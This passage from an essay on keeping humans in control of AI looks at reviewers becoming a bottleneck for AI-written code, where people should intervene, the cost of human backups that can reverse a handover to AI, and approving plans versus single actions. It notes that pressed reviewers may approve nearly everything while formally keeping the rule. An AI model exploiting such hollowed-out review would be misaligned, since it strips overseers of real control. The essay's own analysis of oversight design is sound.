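The rule slows work much more in other settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people reviewing code have become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes it so fast. If people need ten days to write a program and two to review it, an AI that writes it in one day cuts the total from twelve days to three, but no faster AI can get it below two. A company under pressure would be tempted to keep the reviewers but give them less time. They would then approve nearly everything,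 and the company would still be following the rule.

People also have to participate at the right point. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a driverless taxi would be useless to the public if riders had to specify its every action, and that it has no time to consult anyone when it must avoid an accident. People can still decide where taxis may go, how fast they may drive, and who pays when they crash.

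Keeping the ability to reverse the handover to AI interferes least with daily life, because residents go on using the software and pay for a backup. If a town of 12,500 households employed two accountants as that backup, at a hypothetical £60,000 a year each, it would cost each household £9.60 a year. Several towns could share the accountants, unless the towns all use the same supplier and need the accountants in the same month. Residents who don't care about control would still have to pay, but Mill's rule against compulsion would allow this because the service also protects their neighbours.

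Designers can also decide how much a system does without asking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy need not rise with its capability, because developers can choose the two separately. Claude Code users approved nearly every individual action but rejected almost two in five plans, so asking users to approve plans may return more control to them, and tire them less, than asking about each action. These requests only steer users who can switch them off. Making them mandatory overrides users for their own good, and Dworkin would ask for proof that the danger justified it.

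Leaving people to choose works best when each person bears the consequences and can easily go back. A man who lets AI plan his holidays can plan the next one himself. Individual choice works less well for a town, where a majority can close the finance office for everyone, including people who voted to keep it and people too young to vote. A council that prefers not to interfere could at least inform residents by printing on each tax bill, beside the amount due, the date when its staff last produced a budget without AI.
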